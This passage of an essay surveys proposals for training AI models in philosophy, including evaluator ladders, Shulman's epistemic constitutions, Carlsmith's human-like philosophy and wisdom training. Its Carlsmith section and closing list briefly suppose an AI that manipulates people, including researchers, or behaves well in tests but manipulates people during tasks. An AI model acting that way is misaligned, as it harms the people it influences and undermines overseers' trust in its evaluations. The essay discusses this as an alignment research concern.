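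Ruthenis uses a mathematical idea from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let *H* be a short description of it. *H* is a good description if, for each detailed fact,

P(*L*ᵢ | *H* and all the other details) ≈ P(*L*ᵢ | *H*)

Once we know *H*, we learn almost nothing more about *L*ᵢ from the other details. Suppose a gear is equally likely to be steel or brass. If we find that one patch is steel, the probability that another patch is steel rises from 50% to 100%. But if we already know that the gear is steel, we learn nothing new about the second patch by examining the first. "This gear is steel" is therefore part of a good description.

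A bad description fits some examples and fails on others. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Some materials lost weight when they burned, but metals gained weight, so phlogiston had to have positive weight in some cases and negative weight in others.

Ruthenis thinks moral philosophy works similarly. People feel that stealing is bad without always knowing why. Someone can imagine stealing with no chance of being caught, and if it still feels wrong, fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. She may then notice that her objections to stealing, killing and making people cry have something in common, and conclude that she doesn't want to hurt people.

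If Ruthenis is right, developers could train this operation in chemistry or biology, where they can check whether a description works on new examples, and then use it in ethics. He expects any efficient general intelligence to acquire the operation, because dividing the world into parts makes planning take less computation.

The philosophers David Manley and Bradford Saad, who helped judge the competition in which the essay won a prize, thought it describes only part of what philosophers do. Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for the best way to describe their subject. Even a single operation need not be a single skill. Ruthenis says people need many concrete examples from a subject before they can divide it up well, so a model might divide up chemistry well and population ethics badly. In ethics, someone also has to decide which feelings count as data. Ruthenis accepts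 that this is a value judgment, and it may be what two philosophers disagree about.

### Competence by default and a ladder of evaluators

Developers may not need to do anything special to make AI good at philosophy. In a July 2026 guest essay for Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that general superintelligence may bring philosophical competence with it. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they later used for philosophy, even though it did not select for solving Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60% chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI will probably get closer to them than humans even if it doesn't find them.

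One objection is that better reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent. Two people who start with different intuitions about lives barely worth living could each end up with a consistent theory, and at most one would be right. Some problems might also require a particular faculty. For instance, an AI that can't feel pain may not be able to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI picks up many human intuitions from its training data, and that if philosophy requires consciousness, people could build conscious AI to do it.

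Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a ladder of evaluators:

1. Human philosophers grade AI models on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to train models that reason better than the philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan relies on people and AI being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, although they could not have written it. But a commenter on Forethought's website asked why we should believe this about philosophy in general. In a reply below *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai says that people often can't recognise good philosophy, and gives the example that many professional philosophers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This example will convince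 only people who already favour one box, but philosophers' disagreement about the problem suggests that the initial graders could be unreliable.

Mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation's grades have a 90% chance of rewarding real improvement, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several families of models and trusting the answers they converge on. This would catch some mistakes, but families that learned from the same books and initial graders may converge on the same mistake.

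The ladder does not need skill to transfer between subfields, because ethicists could grade ethics and epistemologists could grade epistemology. But it needs a human specialist at the bottom for every separate skill. If the restricted model is right, every problem could need its own ladder, including some problems that no human has studied.

### Shulman's plan to test ways of reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much they favor intuitions over simple theories, or verdicts on particular cases over general principles. Developers would test the AIs on verifiable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy.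 They could also combine answers from AIs with different good constitutions, to reduce the effect of any one constitution's quirks.

This is a way to check a general method without an answer key for philosophy. It also assumes a lot of generality, because ways of reasoning that work well in physics and forecasting must also work well in ethics. Suppose constitutions that strongly prefer simple theories do best in physics. In population ethics, they might favour the simple theory that we should maximise total happiness. That theory implies that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Many people would take this as a reason not to rely on simplicity in ethics.

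A second difficulty is that verifiable questions can't test every rule. Two AIs could predict the weather equally well while giving very different weight to moral intuitions, since moral intuitions are irrelevant to forecasting. The tests would give developers no reason to prefer one AI's ethics to the other's.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right ways of reasoning may differ between verifiable and unverifiable questions but doubts that any other plan would offer more assurance. One suggested improvement, in the reader discussion on Forethought's website, is to require the AIs also to get unverifiable questions right when we are confident of the answer. A reader replied that epistemology involves more than extrapolating from labelled examples, and that we should also ask whether an AI's rules are plausible in themselves. Someone would also have to decide which answers deserve our confidence,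 and a developer who treats a favourite theory as obvious would select AIs that agree with it.

In another exchange, Bentham's Bulldog gives examples of things people know but can't check, including that stars go on existing after they leave the observable universe. A reader answered that this belief comes from a well-supported theory of physics, not from pure thought. If the reader is right, an AI's success on verifiable questions is a good reason to trust it when it extends a tested theory to places nobody can observe. That success is a weaker reason for trust when no tested theory covers the question, which may be the case for the value of creating new people.

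### Philosophy that humans would endorse

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), doubts that there is always an objectively right way to do philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, wants AI to do philosophy in a way that humans would endorse on reflection. If that way depends partly on human psychology and culture, teaching it may be more like raising someone in a tradition than like teaching physics. A model could then reason very well in general and still extend our moral concepts in ways we would reject.

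Carlsmith thinks philosophy matters because AI will have to apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. Manipulation is the main example. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but disagree about emotional rhetoric. A superintelligent AI could influence people in ways that no parent, teacher or advertiser can. It may not be able to ask humans whether a new form of influence is acceptable, because they may not understand the influence, there may not be time, or the AI may know that how it explains the question will determine their answer.

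Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. Sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the capability, but it may still reason differently when it acts. The distinction matters for both training strategies because a model can do well on philosophical tests but not use the same skill during a task. Carlsmith therefore recommends collecting examples of people applying a concept to a new situation they face, not just academic papers.

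Other recommendations combine concrete and general training. They include practising related abilities such as logic, legal analysis and forecasting, using AI to help people grade work they could not have produced, and studying how models change their views when they have a chance to reflect. Carlsmith accepts that philosophy may be harder to grade than other subjects. Forecasters can practise on short-term predictions while they wait for the results of long-term ones, but ethics has no similar substitute.

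Still, Carlsmith does not think developers need to solve all of philosophy first. People often get philosophical questions wrong, and most of their mistakes are not disastrous. Developers could start with AI that avoids obviously dangerous behaviour and use it to help with subtler questions later. Manipulation is more urgent, because AI that helps with this research will already be able to influence the researchers.

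Concrete training is more attractive when fewer problems are urgent, even on the bundle view. In the invented example, suppose only five problems are urgent and the developer can train the model on four of them. Concrete training then gains at least 4, even if nothing carries over, while broad training gains 2, at a fixed 0.4 per problem. The developer would still have to identify the urgent problems correctly.

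### Training for wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), by Samuel Johnson, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, centres on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Ruthenis has a similar idea of wisdom. For instance, someone who has to get up early may reason that 15 more minutes with a good book will do no harm. This is true, but the same reasoning kept her up until dawn last week. A wise person considers how well this kind of reasoning has worked before and goes to bed.

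Metacognition could be useful even if philosophical skills are very narrow. Suppose a model handles 12 of 20 problems well and the other eight badly. If it flags six of those eight as beyond its ability and requests help, only two failures go unnoticed. Developers can train this ability on verifiable questions by rewarding a model for confidence that matches its accuracy. However, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy in chemistry may not be as well calibrated in ethics.

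The AI safety writer Chris Leong compares four ways to make a wise AI adviser. Developers can train a model to imitate people they consider wise, or train it to be wise using human demonstrations and feedback. They can try to work out what wisdom is and build an AI on those principles, or give decision-makers many wise sayings and stories in the hope that some will help. Only building on principles requires a theory of wisdom. Imitation needs only examples, but a model may copy a wise person's cautious tone without learning when caution is appropriate.

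Manley warns against treating mysterious insight as a sign of wisdom. Traditions and hunches sometimes contain useful lessons that nobody can explain, but they can also preserve old mistakes. If a model gives advice without reasons people can follow, it will be hard for them to tell whether the advice is a useful lesson or an old mistake. Developers who reward wisdom should therefore reward clear reasoning, not just answers that sound deep.

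### Dividing the effort

The proposals need different amounts of generality:

| Proposal | What has to carry over | If each skill covers only one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit general method (Dai) | One method, to all philosophical problems | There is no such method to find |
| Competence by default | Ability in other fields, to philosophy | Models have gaps wherever they lacked practice |
| Shulman's plan | Ways of reasoning, from verifiable questions to philosophy | Success in forecasting says little about ethics |
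| Ladder of evaluators | Nothing between subfields, if each has its own graders | Each problem needs its own ladder |
| Examples of human-like philosophy (Carlsmith) | Skill with a concept, to new situations | Examples about manipulation help only with manipulation |
| Training for wisdom | Habits such as checking one's reasoning, to any topic | Models may have doubts in the wrong places |

Training a model in both general method and topic knowledge makes sense if good work requires both. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of using the right method and an independent 50% chance of knowing enough about the topic, so it succeeds 25% of the time. If the developer can add 40 percentage points in total, putting them all into method raises the success rate to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Splitting them equally raises it to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

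Developers can also run a small experiment before they commit most of their budget. In the earlier example of 20 problems with *k* at 1.6, suppose *t* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45. Concrete training would gain 4.8 units in the first case and 11.2 in the second, while wisdom training would gain 1.6 and 14.4, so each gains 8 on average. A developer who knew *t* would choose concrete training in the first case and wisdom training in the second, for an average gain of 9.6. If gains are proportional to spending, learning *t* would be worth up to a sixth of the budget.

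Several results should change how a developer divides the effort:

- If training on problems in ethics also improves arguments in epistemology, by more than practice with other kinds of argument does, concrete training deserves more of the budget. The developer can then choose the problems with the clearest feedback.
- If wisdom training improves performance on new problems by more than concrete training of the same cost, it deserves more.
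- If models improve only on the problems they practise, the developer should list the problems that matter most and recruit specialists to grade each one. Metacognition also becomes more valuable, as long as models can recognise problems outside their training.
- If gains disappear when philosophers with different views do the grading, better grading should come before more training of either kind.
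- If models reason well about manipulation in tests but manipulate people while doing other work, more philosophical problems of the same kind are unlikely to help. The developer should train the model on situations in which it has to act.
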